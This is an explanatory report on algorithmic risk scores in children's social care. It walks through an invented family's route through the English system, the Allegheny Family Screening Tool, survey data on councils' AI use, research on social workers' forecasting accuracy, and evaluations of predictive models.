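# Algorithmic risk scores and social workers' professional judgment in children's services

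## What a risk flag is and where it meets a social worker's decision

Children's services departments in English councils support families in difficulty and protect children from abuse and neglect. Staff often have to judge, on incomplete information, whether a teacher's worry merits a home visit, whether a bruise has an innocent explanation, or whether a child can safely stay with her parents. Over the past decade or so, some councils have added a statistical forecast to that information. A predictive risk model is a statistical model fitted to past records that estimates how likely a recorded outcome is for a given child or family. A risk score is the number or band the model gives to one child or family. A risk flag is the alert that staff see when the score passes a set threshold.

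In *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*, Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020) asked whether such models can be ethical and under what circumstances. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research body for the sector, commissioned the review, and the Department for Education funded it. The researchers came from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and the Rees Centre at the University of Oxford. They reviewed the literature and compared existing ethical codes. They also held a roundtable with 31 stakeholders from government, councils, universities, charities and companies, and a workshop with 10 family members with experience of children's social care. They did not claim that the review was exhaustive.

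### One family's route through the English system

In an invented example, Kelly has a nine-year-old son, Jordan, and a three-year-old daughter, Mia. Jordan's teacher rings the council because he has come to school hungry for a fortnight and talks about his mother's boyfriend smashing things. The call is at first a contact, which only means that someone has passed on information. If the worker who takes it thinks that children's services may have to act, it becomes a referral, and a screening worker decides whether to close it, offer the family early help, or send a social worker to assess. That decision is made quickly, based on the teacher's account and whatever the council already has on record. In Kelly's case, the records show rent arrears, a police call-out the year before and an old concern from a health visitor that led to no action. A flag at this stage would reach the screening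 worker and the manager who signs off the decision, neither of whom has met Kelly.

Early help is voluntary support, such as a parenting course or advice on arrears, for families who do not meet the threshold for statutory intervention, and Kelly can turn it down. Here a flag could come before any phone call, because a council can run a model over the records of thousands of households and give the early help team a list of families to approach. Leslie and colleagues found that recent English examples of machine learning in children's services centred on the Troubled Families Programme, a government scheme that ran in phases from 2012 to 2020 for families with several problems, such as truancy, unemployment, crime and domestic abuse. Some councils used models under the programme to find families and target support. Without a flag from a search of records, nobody would have been deciding whether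 to approach Kelly that week, whereas a screening flag bears on a decision that somebody had to make anyway.

Suppose the screening manager decides on an assessment. A social worker visits, sees both children, speaks to the school and the GP, and judges whether the children are "in need". Under the Children Act 1989, the term covers disabled children and any child who, without council services, is unlikely to reach a reasonable standard of health or development, or whose development is likely to suffer significantly. She considers the children's developmental needs, Kelly's capacity to meet them, and their wider family and surroundings. If the council keeps the score on the case file, she may well read it before she visits.

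On the second visit Mia has a bruise that nobody can explain. When a council has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm, it must carry out an enquiry under section 47 of the Act. The social worker's manager agrees with police and health colleagues how to do this, so people outside the council could now see a flag on the file too. It is hard to say how much weight the flag should have. The legal test concerns this particular child, and Leslie and colleagues caution against deciding an individual case solely on patterns in aggregate data.

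If the enquiry confirms the suspicion, the professionals and the family meet at a child protection conference, which may put Mia on a child protection plan. Later conferences review the plan. The chair and the social worker might see a score here, most plausibly when deciding whether it is safe to end the plan. If the plan fails, the council can ask the family court for a care order under section 31, or Kelly can agree under section 20 to Mia living elsewhere for a time. A score would most likely reach the judge through the council's evidence, where Kelly's lawyer could challenge it.

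A flag could appear at any of these points, but it is easiest to justify at the front door, where cases are most numerous and information is most limited. Councils judged about 0.4 million of the 1.5 million children referred between 2014–15 and 2016–17 not to be in need, according to government figures that Leslie and colleagues cite.

### From past records to a flag

Developers start with old cases whose outcomes they know. Each case becomes a row of data recording what the council could have known on the day of the referral (earlier referrals, the children's ages, police contacts) and what happened afterwards. A fitting procedure then finds the weights that best predict the outcome from the earlier information. This is called supervised learning because every training example includes its known outcome. Leslie and colleagues found it to be the most widely used kind of machine learning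 in children's social care, partly because developers can test such a model against existing data.

A common and fairly simple version is logistic regression. It gives the probability *p* of the outcome as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

where each *x* is a fact about the case, such as the number of earlier referrals, and each *b* is the weight that the fitting procedure has attached to it. A positive weight pushes the probability up, a negative weight pulls it down, and the formula keeps the result between 0 and 1. Developers often convert the probability into a coarser score, say from 1 to 20, before any worker sees it.

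The hardest choice in designing a model is probably which outcome it should predict. Council databases record what people reported and what services did about it, but not harm itself, so a model has to predict a proxy for harm, and it matters a great deal how closely that proxy tracks harm. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) reports that the first version of the county's tool predicted both a child's removal from home and a further referral about the same child. The county later dropped re-referral because high scores could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect.

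The county kept removal as the outcome its score predicts. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) defends this choice on the grounds that a judge orders removal in a process that includes lawyers for the parents, the children and the county, so the outcome is reasonably independent of the agency whose staff use the score. This argument is fair but limited. Cases generally come before the judge because the agency has investigated and acted, and the records do not distinguish undiscovered harm from no harm.

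The county's own wording is also loose. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The 2024 paper describes it as the likelihood of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. If the model is still the one in the paper, a worker who relied on the web page would think the score covers more kinds of harm than it does.

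*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), a technical paper on hotline screening, describes a further difficulty, which is that the decision to investigate can itself change the chance of the outcome. Suppose a social worker visits a family like Kelly's, the visit leads to help, and the help works. The record then shows no removal. A model fitted to many such records without correction will rate similar families as safer than they would have been without a visit.

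Last comes the threshold. Statistics alone cannot fix it, because it depends on which mistakes a council would rather make. A false positive is a child or family flagged for whom the predicted outcome does not follow. A false negative is a child or family not flagged for whom it does. Suppose a council scores 1,000 referred families, and 50 of them will go on to have the predicted outcome. With invented figures, two possible thresholds might compare like this:

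| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Families flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged, and the outcome follows | 30 | 40 |
| False positives | 70 | 160 |
| False negatives | 20 | 10 |
| Precision | 30% | 20% |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the predicted outcome follows, here 30 out of 100 at the higher threshold. Recall is the share of cases with the outcome that the model flagged, here 30 out of 50. Lowering the threshold identifies ten more cases with the outcome but adds ninety more false positives. Leslie and colleagues list the harms of both kinds of error: stigma, stress, wasted time and intrusion into private life for families wrongly flagged, and a lack of protection for children the model misses.

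Overall accuracy doesn't show this trade-off. At the higher threshold, the model is right about 910 families in 1,000, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 950.

A family counted as a false positive may still have problems. Kelly could be in serious trouble, accept help and keep her children at home, and an evaluation would still count her flag as an error. A correct prediction of removal also does not show that removal was the right decision.

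### Checklists and dashboards

Statistical risk assessment in child protection is older than machine learning. An actuarial tool is a checklist that the worker fills in herself, with items and weights based on statistics from past cases. About two thirds of US states use some version of one such tool, Structured Decision Making. Other checklists are consensus-based, with items that experts agreed on from research and experience. Researchers contrast both kinds with "clinical" risk assessment, which *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) explains is another name for professional judgment, a trained worker's own assessment of a family's situation and of what should be done.

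A checklist and a predictive risk model may rest on similar statistics, but their inputs come from different places. The worker answers each question on a checklist herself, so she has to think about it and knows what went into the total. A predictive risk model takes its inputs, often hundreds of them, from databases, and she may see only the result. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services considers the worker's part in a checklist a weakness because the form has to be short, some of its items are subjective, and busy people fill it in wrongly. These complaints are reasonable, though the agency has a model of its own to defend. Filling in the form by hand also keeps the worker aware of the reasons for a high total.

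Some dashboards only bring records together, without choosing an outcome to predict or estimating its probability. The Department for Education's *AI & technology in children's social care* (2026), a consultation document, uses the term "single views" for tools that assemble data on one person from several services. Such a tool would put Kelly's arrears, the police call-out and the health visitor's concern on one screen and leave the worker to interpret them. A council might add an alert for, say, three police call-outs in a year, but this would not be a risk flag, because it applies a rule to past events and does not estimate a future outcome. The same software can both assemble records and make predictions, so it is difficult to tell from a product's name whether a council is predicting anything.

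### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Most of the field studies of workers using risk scores come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help child welfare hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means opening an investigation, or "screen it out". State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations immediately, so the tool matters mainly for the rest, known as general protective service referrals, which the county can choose whether to investigate. These made up 11,751 of its 15,768 referrals in 2017.

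A call screener takes down the caller's account, identifies everyone in the household and searches the county's linked records, which cover child protection, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, the county jail and other services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the hotline by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, reports that these records run to hundreds of data elements, which a worker processing a call cannot use systematically. The tool was meant to solve this problem by condensing them into one score, chiefly for cases where the call itself leaves the risk unclear.

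For the first version, developers analysed nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and had 800 pieces of administrative data to choose from. Their logistic regression used more than 100 factors for each child. Once the details are in the system, the screener must click a button to generate the scores before anyone finalises the decision. Every child in the household gets a score from 1 to 20, including those the caller didn't mention, and the screen displays the highest. In April 2017 about one referral in ten produced no score, because the county held no more than basic demographic details on anyone involved.

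Under the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out in April 2024, the software shows the screener the label "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and sets the decision to screen-in by default, when the score is 18 to 20 and the household has at least one child under 16. It shows "low-risk protocol" and defaults to screen-out when the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are seven or older. Otherwise, it shows the number and sets no default.

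Intake supervisors can override the default, and the county says they regularly do. They could also override it in the first version of the tool, even though the county called the top category "mandatory screen-in". The county had chosen the threshold for that category to catch as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse. Yet supervisors followed the default in only 61% of the referrals so marked between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

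Once a case goes to investigation, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. In 2019 the county said that the courts had no access to it either.

This arrangement makes Allegheny an imperfect stand-in for an English council. Its score informs one decision, which hotline staff make about a family they will probably never meet. If an English council put a flag on the case file, the social worker who visits the family would see it, and perhaps so would everyone who opened the file later. At the two ends of the score range, the Allegheny screener also gets a label and a preset decision, so staff there could be changing what they do because of the information in the score or simply because overriding the default takes effort. An English flag without a default might well have a weaker effect at screening, but one that stayed on the file could affect decisions for longer.

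### How things stand in England in 2026

The best recent figures on English councils' use of AI in children's services come from the Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), a survey that the Department for Education published in July. Between 13 November and 14 December 2025, 110 of 151 councils answered, mostly through heads of data or digital and other senior staff. Eighty-seven of them, or 79% after weighting, were using AI in children's services, but the figures do not establish how many councils use risk flags.

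That figure combines two kinds of AI. The questionnaire defined AI to include both generative systems, which produce text or images, and predictive systems, which try to forecast an outcome, but asked a single yes-or-no question covering both. The follow-up question about products gives a better idea of which systems the councils meant. Of the councils using AI, 95% used Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, and 53% used Magic Notes, which records social workers' conversations and drafts the write-up. Ten percent used Minute, a government tool for taking minutes, and 5% each used ChatGPT and Gemini.

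None of the products named in the questionnaire is a risk-scoring model. Seven councils reported an in-house product and sixteen ticked "other". These could include predictive risk models, but the published tables do not break them down. Other councils may also be running a model that the person filling in the survey does not think of as AI. In a separate question about systems for processing data, one council selected Xantura, a company that has supplied English councils with risk-prediction software. The survey did not ask what that council uses it for.

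The self-ratings are even less help. Eleven councils rated their use of data at a level whose description includes "predictive/prescriptive analytics support decisions", but the same description also covers online services and the measurement of outcomes, so a council could choose it without having a predictive model. The answers on skills are more useful, at least for judging who could build or check a model. Only a third of councils had staff doing statistical analysis, such as regression, in their daily work on children's data, and about half of those described the staff as partly trained or untrained in it. These figures may slightly overstate the sector's skills, because the councils that did not reply were more likely than those that did to be rated "requires improvement" by Ofsted, the inspectorate (32% against 15%).

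The government does not appear to have better numbers. The Department for Education's call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), ran from 9 March to 1 May. When it opened, the department said it had "limited information" on how practitioners were using such technology. The call's definition of AI covered predictions as well as generated content and recommendations, so a count of AI users from the replies would have the same defect as the survey unless someone separated predictions from the rest. techUK, a trade body whose members include companies that sell these systems to councils, responded that most current uses are low-risk support tasks: summarising case records, transcribing meetings and querying existing data in ordinary language. Suppliers know what they are selling but have an interest in describing it as low-risk, and techUK's summary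 of its response includes no count.

The AI uses that councils have named are therefore mostly transcription and drafting, and the share that is prediction is unknown. A social worker in 2026 is much more likely to have software that writes up her visit to Kelly than software that scored Kelly beforehand, though more councils may be using scoring software than the published answers show.

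## What professional judgment is and how accurate it has proved

A social worker who sees a risk flag is usually already forming her own professional judgment, which can be divided into four parts. She gathers facts about the family, interprets them with the family's help, forecasts what is likely to happen to the children, and decides what response would be proportionate. In practice she moves back and forth between these parts, but the division matters because a risk score is only a forecast.

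Wilkins and Meindl (2022), in *Can Child Protection Social Workers Forecast Future Actions, Events and Outcomes?*, distinguish between predictions, forecasts and decisions. A prediction is a statement of what will happen, and it turns out right or wrong. A forecast is a statement of how likely something is, so nobody can tell from one case whether a forecast of 30% was good. A decision is a commitment to action, and when a conference or a court makes it, the social worker contributes a recommendation.

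Suppose two social workers have each looked into the bruise on Kelly's daughter Mia. Both think there is a 30% chance that Mia will come to serious harm within a year if the council does nothing more. One recommends support at home with Kelly's agreement, because a grandmother lives nearby and Kelly still rings the council when things go wrong. The other wants a child protection conference, because Mia is three and can't tell anyone what is happening. A risk score would not resolve their disagreement, since they already agree about the risk. Wilkins and Meindl likewise say that, of the children a worker judges to be at high risk, some should come into care, some should live with relatives, and others should stay at home with support.

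The two workers may also differ in their forecasts of whether Kelly would stop ringing if the council called a conference. A model could in principle estimate what would happen under each plan, but an ordinary risk score is a single number for the family. Still, no forecast can determine how much intrusion a 30% chance of harm justifies.

A score also helps a little with gathering facts, because the model draws on records that a busy worker may not have time to read, but it can't add anything that nobody has recorded.

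### What a visit adds to the records

Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, made an influential case for professional judgment in *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2011). The government commissioned the review in June 2010, and a central question was how to improve professionals' judgments about children who may need protection. According to a summary by the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), Munro concluded that the system had become too bureaucratic and too focused on compliance, and that it should value and develop expertise. In a passage quoted by UK Human Rights Blog (2011), the review calls for a better balance between rules, principles and expertise, and describes helping children as "a human process".

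Relationship-based practice is an approach to social work that uses the relationship between worker and family both to understand the family and to help it. Its supporters would say that a worker can learn things in Kelly's flat that she could not learn from the council's records. She can see whether there is food in the kitchen, whether Mia goes to her mother when she is frightened, and whether Jordan goes quiet when the boyfriend walks in. She can ask Kelly to show her where Mia fell. An experienced worker may also notice something that reminds her of earlier families before she can explain why it matters. Psychologists often describe expert intuition as this kind of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back relevant information from memory.

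The family's own account matters partly because records are incomplete. The council knows that Kelly has rent arrears and that the police came to the flat last year. It may not know that the arrears built up while she was between jobs, or that she called the police herself. She may be lying or leaving things out, so the worker has to check what she says against other evidence. But Kelly also knows what help she would accept, and a plan that depends on her cooperation is unlikely to work if nobody has asked her.

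In *Can Social Workers Forecast Future Actions, Events, and Outcomes?*, Meindl and Wilkins (2025) argue that, in fairness, parents should have the chance to prove a worker's negative forecast wrong. A worker might doubt that a father will stop drinking but still refer him to an alcohol service, because he has a right to support and she could be mistaken.

Unlike a weather forecast, a social worker's forecast can change what happens. Wilkins and Meindl point out that a worker's view of the risk affects how willing a parent is to engage with services, which in turn affects the worker's view. If a worker expects further domestic abuse and helps the family prevent it, her forecast will look wrong because her help worked.

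These are good reasons to visit families and listen to them, but weaker reasons to think that social workers forecast well, because someone can know a family closely and still be wrong about the next six months. Accuracy is also only one of five standards that Wilkins and Meindl take from a review by Hood and colleagues. The others are consistency between workers, the outcomes for children, sound and ethical practice, and equal treatment of different groups. Accuracy is the easiest standard to use when comparing a worker with a risk score.

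### How to score a forecast

The Cardiff researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which takes its name from Glenn Brier, who published a paper on checking weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

*B* = (1 − *x*)² + (0 − *y*)²

where *x* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened and *y* is the probability she gave to the outcome that didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible.

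Suppose a worker reads a referral and estimates a 70% chance that, within 12 weeks, the council will hold a strategy meeting, where professionals from different agencies plan what to do. If the council holds the meeting, *x* is 0.7 and *y* is 0.3, so she scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If it doesn't, *x* is 0.3 and *y* is 0.7, so she scores 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. Squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily, so if she had forecast 95% and the council had not held the meeting, she would have scored about 1.8.

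Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.50. The Cardiff papers call this score "chance" and report how far above or below it people score.

### The 21,193 forecasts

In the largest of these studies, *Can Social Workers Estimate the Likelihood of Future Actions and Events?* (2023), Wilkins and Meindl asked 581 social workers to read anonymised versions of real referrals to children's services. All said they were qualified and working with children and families in England. One of the 12 referrals came from a community mental health nurse and concerned a boy, Aadesh, whose uncle was using and selling drugs in the family home. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was, for instance, that Aadesh would come into care within six months or that someone would refer him again. The researchers then compared the 21,193 answers with the outcomes recorded in the case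 files.

They mainly looked at calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she rates as 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Share expected from a perfect forecaster | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | 6,849 | 10% | 12.8% |
| 20–39% | 2,385 | 30% | 23.7% |
| 40–59% | 4,053 | 50% | 29.3% |
| 60–79% | 3,763 | 70% | 39.6% |
| 80–100% | 4,143 | 90% | 60.2% |

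Events that the social workers considered more likely did happen more often, at every step. But their estimates above 20% were too high, and those in the upper bands were much too high. Events they said would definitely happen did so 65% of the time, and events they said definitely wouldn't happen did so 9% of the time. Results also varied widely between referrals. For one of the 12, only 9% of the events that respondents rated at 80% or more took place, while for another the figure was 79%.

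Wilkins and Benett (2025) report in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* that the same workers had an average Brier score of 0.49, barely better than they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The best individual scored 0.22 and the worst 1.55. Wilkins and Benett also report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.68 for social workers on similar tasks. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. A coin toss would give 0.50 and perfect ranking 1.

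A group can rank events fairly well and still get a poor Brier score if its probabilities are too high overall. The published calibration figures imply that about 31% of the forecasts were for events that happened. If each forecast is treated as a separate yes-or-no question, someone who answered 31% every time would have scored about 0.43, better than the workers' average. This is a harsh standard, because nobody could have known that figure beforehand. If the workers' forecasts in each band had matched how often those events happened, they would have scored about 0.37. The workers seem to have had useful information about which events were more likely, but to have translated it poorly into probabilities.

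The design of the questionnaire may explain some of this. For each referral, two questions each listed four alternatives, such as no plan, a child in need plan, a child protection plan or a plan for a child in care, and asked for a separate percentage for each. Only one of the four could happen, but nobody told the respondents that their answers should add up to 100. Anyone who gave each alternative 40% would overestimate overall, whatever they thought of the family. "Chance", meaning an answer of 50% to everything, is a poor benchmark for these questions because the four answers would add up to 200%.

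The findings also do not show that social workers exaggerate danger in particular. The questions covered both bad events and good ones, such as a mother attending an antenatal appointment, and the researchers did not compare the two types systematically. Wilkins and Meindl suggest that workers may have learned to avoid underestimating because they are criticised most when they miss abuse. That is plausible, but the findings are not strong evidence for it because they combine overestimates of good and bad events.

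Many of the questions were also about what the council would do. A worker from elsewhere could read Aadesh's situation correctly and still get the answer wrong because that council had a higher threshold than hers. Wilkins and Meindl (2022) explain that they did not ask directly whether a child would suffer significant harm because nobody can measure such harm objectively. The studies therefore use proxies for harm, much as predictive risk models do.

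The researchers recruited volunteer respondents through social media and emails to a small number of councils. Respondents had only a short referral to go on, and couldn't ring the school or discuss the case with a manager. Wilkins and Meindl don't claim that the results generalise, and they ran no tests of statistical significance. The study is best treated as a measure of what individual social workers can do with roughly the information in a first referral. A screening flag would reach them at about the same stage.

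### Experience and knowing the family

Meindl and Wilkins asked 63 social workers and social work students to make forecasts about real referrals in two surveys, six to eight months apart. The average score was 0.47, or 6% better than chance, and individual scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.88. Scores in the two rounds correlated moderately (*r* = 0.37), so some people are probably better at this than others. But none of the characteristics the researchers examined, including years of experience, current role and qualifications, significantly predicted who forecast better. With only 63 people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience.

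The 2022 study comes closest to testing whether contact with families makes social workers' judgment more accurate. Over eight months, two social workers from an inner London council made 249 forecasts about five families on their own caseloads, answering questions they had written themselves. Lower scores were better, and chance would have scored 0.50. The worker who had qualified in 2016 scored 0.44, 12% better than chance, and the newly qualified worker scored 0.53, 6% worse. Both did better on questions whose answers were known sooner, although this relationship was very weak for the newly qualified worker.

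Two people are far too few to settle whether knowing a family improves forecasts, let alone whether experience explains the gap between the two, but the results show no sign that knowing a family gives a large and reliable advantage. Wilkins and Meindl suggest that too much information can make it harder to see what matters. Differences between the families may also have affected accuracy. Forecasts were most accurate for the two families where the authorities and the courts had already decided to remove the children permanently, which probably made the families' futures more stable.

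The 2023 paper describes two studies in which other English researchers tried to infer accuracy from what happened after real decisions. Forrester followed 400 referrals that councils had closed fairly quickly and found that only 11 children came back because of actual or suspected maltreatment, which he took as a sign of comparatively high accuracy. Farmer and Lutman followed 138 cases in which a child had gone home from care and found that, over five years, 59% of the children suffered further maltreatment and 65% returned to care. The two results are compatible because serious abuse is rare among closed referrals, so a worker who closes them will usually be right, whereas children going home from care are already at much higher risk. A single accuracy figure for social workers would hide this difference.

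### Slow revision and uneven decisions

In *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work* (1999), Munro analysed all 45 child abuse inquiry reports published in Britain between 1973 and 1994. She found that professionals relied on a narrow range of evidence, favoured information that was easy to obtain and overlooked important facts that other professionals knew. Her *Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes in child protection work*, also based on 45 reports, found that social workers were persistently slow to revise their judgments. For example, a social worker who decides on the first visit that a parent is coping may explain away a bruise she sees on the child at the second.

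Munro was careful about blaming social workers. In 42% of the reports, the inquiries did not criticise them, and she noted that psychologists find the same reluctance to change one's mind in people generally. Inquiries mostly examine cases that ended terribly, and the investigators know the outcome. Inquiries can show how a mistaken first impression persisted, but they don't measure how often first impressions are mistaken.

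Council records also cover ordinary cases. Tupper, Broad and colleagues (2017) analysed such records for the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public policy. *Decision-Making in Children's Social Care* covers 123,131 cases involving about 49,000 children in three English councils between July 2010 and June 2014. The researchers looked at whether a referral led to further action, usually an assessment, and used regression to control for other recorded facts such as the child's age and who had made the referral.

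In all three councils, weekend referrals were less likely to lead to further action. In the first, the chance of further action was 7 percentage points lower on Saturday than on Monday, and 3 points lower on Sunday. Caseloads were not consistently related to decisions. Ten more cases per team was associated with a 3.8-point fall in the chance of further action in the first council and a 0.8-point rise in the second. In the third, where figures were available only for the whole service, higher caseloads were again associated with less action.

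Tupper and colleagues stress that these are correlations, which don't establish that tired or overstretched staff are to blame. People may refer different kinds of cases at weekends, in ways the records don't capture, and different staff may be on duty. If weekend staff were wrongly turning away serious cases, more of those cases should turn out to be serious later. This happened in the first council, but in the third, weekend referrals were the least likely to become serious. This check is also imperfect, because "serious" mostly meant that the council had put a more intensive plan in place, which is another decision by the same department.

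In the second council, referrals were 8 percentage points less likely to lead to action when the records showed that the parents had a history of domestic violence, alcoholism or drug use. This result looks more worrying because these cases were more likely to become serious. Tupper and colleagues wonder whether staff had come to see trouble in such families as normal. They also suggest a more innocent explanation, that other agencies were already helping.

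Racial differences are similarly hard to interpret. In all three councils, referrals about Black, Asian and mixed-race children were more likely than those about white children to lead to further action, and more likely to become serious cases. Staff may have been biased, or the children may have had greater needs that the data did not capture. The same department makes both decisions, so we can't use the later one to work out which explanation is right.

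### Improving the forecasts

Much of the evidence on improving forecasts comes from outside social work. Wilkins and Meindl cite research in which training people to recognise their own biases improved accuracy by about 10%. Other work they cite links better forecasts to more time for deliberation and to structured discussion in diverse groups. In their study of the two London workers, updated forecasts were more accurate on average than those made only once. This fits Munro's concern that workers are slow to revise their judgments, but the two workers chose which forecasts to revisit, and later forecasts may have been easier.

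Tupper and colleagues recommend giving social workers better feedback from their own councils' data. This seems a sensible remedy for the kind of error in the Cardiff results. A worker who tends to say 80% when the right figure is 60% can hardly correct the habit if she never finds out how often such events happen.

Wilkins and Benett gave ChatGPT 3.5, a general-purpose AI system, the same 12 referrals and forecasting questions as the social workers and told it to answer as an experienced child protection social worker. It averaged 0.42 against the workers' 0.49, where lower is better, and did better on 11 of the 12 referrals, although one of those was a tie to two decimal places. The difference in averages was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.065), and the best social worker was far more accurate than ChatGPT. The published table needs some caution because, for one referral, it lists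 a best individual score that is worse than the average, which is impossible.

The researchers used a version of ChatGPT that was already old when the paper appeared and asked it each question only once, so the result is a poor guide to what current systems can do. The result also doesn't show how ChatGPT would affect social workers' forecasts, because the workers had made theirs in an earlier study without seeing its answers. A worker who saw the answers might improve her forecast, ignore them or make a mistake by following them.

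## How accurate the risk scores are

Psychologists were comparing experts' forecasts with statistical ones long before anyone could ask ChatGPT about a referral. Their findings support a simple argument for risk scores:

1. In many fields, statistical rules forecast at least as well as unaided judgment.
2. Child protection is one of those fields.
3. Accuracy should settle which method to use.

If all three premises hold, a council should trust the score over the social worker's forecast. Decades of evidence support the first premise. Much less evidence supports the second, and the models performed poorly in the main English test of it.

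### Statistical rules against unaided judgment

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl found about twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of a statistical rule for the same event, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The experts weighed the information in their heads, while the rule combined it by a fixed formula. The experts did better in hardly any of the studies. By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, nearly 100 comparisons had produced much the same result.

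William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Statistical methods were substantially better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in at most about one in six. In many of the others, the two were about equally accurate. This is a smaller advantage than enthusiasts sometimes suggest, though where accuracy is similar, there is still reason to prefer the cheaper method.

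Consistency probably explains part of the advantage. A rule gives rent arrears the same weight on Saturday as on Monday, whereas the three English councils in the Behavioural Insights Team's study were less likely to act on weekend referrals. The rule's weights also come from known outcomes, while social workers often don't find out whether their forecasts were right. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to rules when they had information from interviews, which suggests that a visit may not improve a forecast.

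It is fairly easy to find out whether someone on parole has committed a recorded breach, but much harder to find out whether a child came to harm after the council closed her case. People can only build a rule from outcomes that someone has observed, so success in other fields doesn't guarantee success in children's services.

### Comparisons from child protection

Christopher Baird and Dennis Wagner compared three American risk assessment tools in *The Relative Validity of Actuarial- and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems* (2000). The actuarial tool separated families with high and low rates of later recorded maltreatment better than the two consensus-based tools. Baird and Wagner worked for the organisation that had developed the actuarial tool, so their result needed independent support.

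Claudia van der Put and colleagues pooled 30 studies of risk assessment instruments in *Predicting Child Maltreatment* (2017). Actuarial instruments performed better than those that leave the weighing to the worker. The average AUC across all the instruments was 0.68, the same figure that Wilkins and Benett give for social workers making forecasts from short referrals. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but these results give little reason to think that the instruments are much more accurate than social workers.

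Both studies compared one kind of instrument with another, so neither shows how a predictive risk model would compare with a social worker using no instrument. A fair test would have both forecast the same outcome for the same cases, and would record the worker's forecast before she saw the score.

*Better Together?* (2025), an American field experiment, reports that in California between 2014 and 2019, most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had already been the subject of a report that nobody investigated. But some of those earlier reports may have contained no warning that anyone could have recognised, so the figure doesn't show how many of these children a model would have found.

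Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, came closer to a direct comparison. They used 173,044 referrals to Danish child protection services from 2016 and 2017 and trained models to predict whether the authorities would remove the child within four months, which happened in 3.6% of cases. Their best model had an AUC of about 0.87. Danish caseworkers don't use such models, so no score had influenced their decisions.

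The researchers then looked for cases that caseworkers had missed. They counted a referral as missed if the authorities did not intervene during the four-month investigation period but did so shortly afterwards. Missed cases made up 15.2% of the referrals without an intervention in that period, and more than 60% of the missed cases were in the top fifth of the model's risk ranking.

This is the best evidence here that a model can pick up cases caseworkers overlook, but a late intervention may follow a new event rather than an earlier mistake. The measure also counts only the caseworkers' misses, and leaves out children they rightly helped whom the model would have ranked low. The top fifth also covers a lot of families, with about 35,000 referrals in 21 months. Even if it had included every child the authorities removed, fewer than one in five of those referrals would have ended in removal.

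### The What Works pilot

What Works for Children's Social Care published the main English test of the scores' accuracy in September 2020. Over 18 months, Vicky Clayton, Michael Sanders and colleagues worked with four councils, in the North West, South West, West Midlands and South East, to build models from three to seven years of each council's records.

Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict, eight in all, which CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) lists. One was whether a case that had been closed without action would come back within 12 months and escalate to a child protection plan or care. Another was whether a family that had finished early help would need statutory services within a year. The rest also concerned whether a case would reopen or escalate after a point where a social worker had to decide what to do.

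The researchers built some versions of the models with only structured data, such as dates and categories, and added text from social workers' reports and assessments to others. They trained some versions only on earlier cases and used them to forecast later ones, as a council would have to. CYP Now reports 24 models, although four versions for each of eight outcomes would make 32.

The team decided in advance to call a model a success if its average precision was above 0.65, and none of the models reached that threshold. Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* reports that the models missed four out of five children at risk on average, and were wrong six times out of ten when they flagged a child.

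The 65% bar is for average precision, though Community Care calls it "precision" and the University of Oxford's *Automating analysis*, a summary of a later workshop where Sanders spoke, calls it "accuracy". Average precision differs from both. It is calculated from a list of cases ranked from highest to lowest risk. At each case where the outcome occurred, precision is the share of cases down to that point that had the outcome, and average precision is the mean of those figures. Suppose a list of ten families contains two with the outcome, ranked first and fifth. Precision is 100% at the first and 40% at the fifth, so average precision is 70%.

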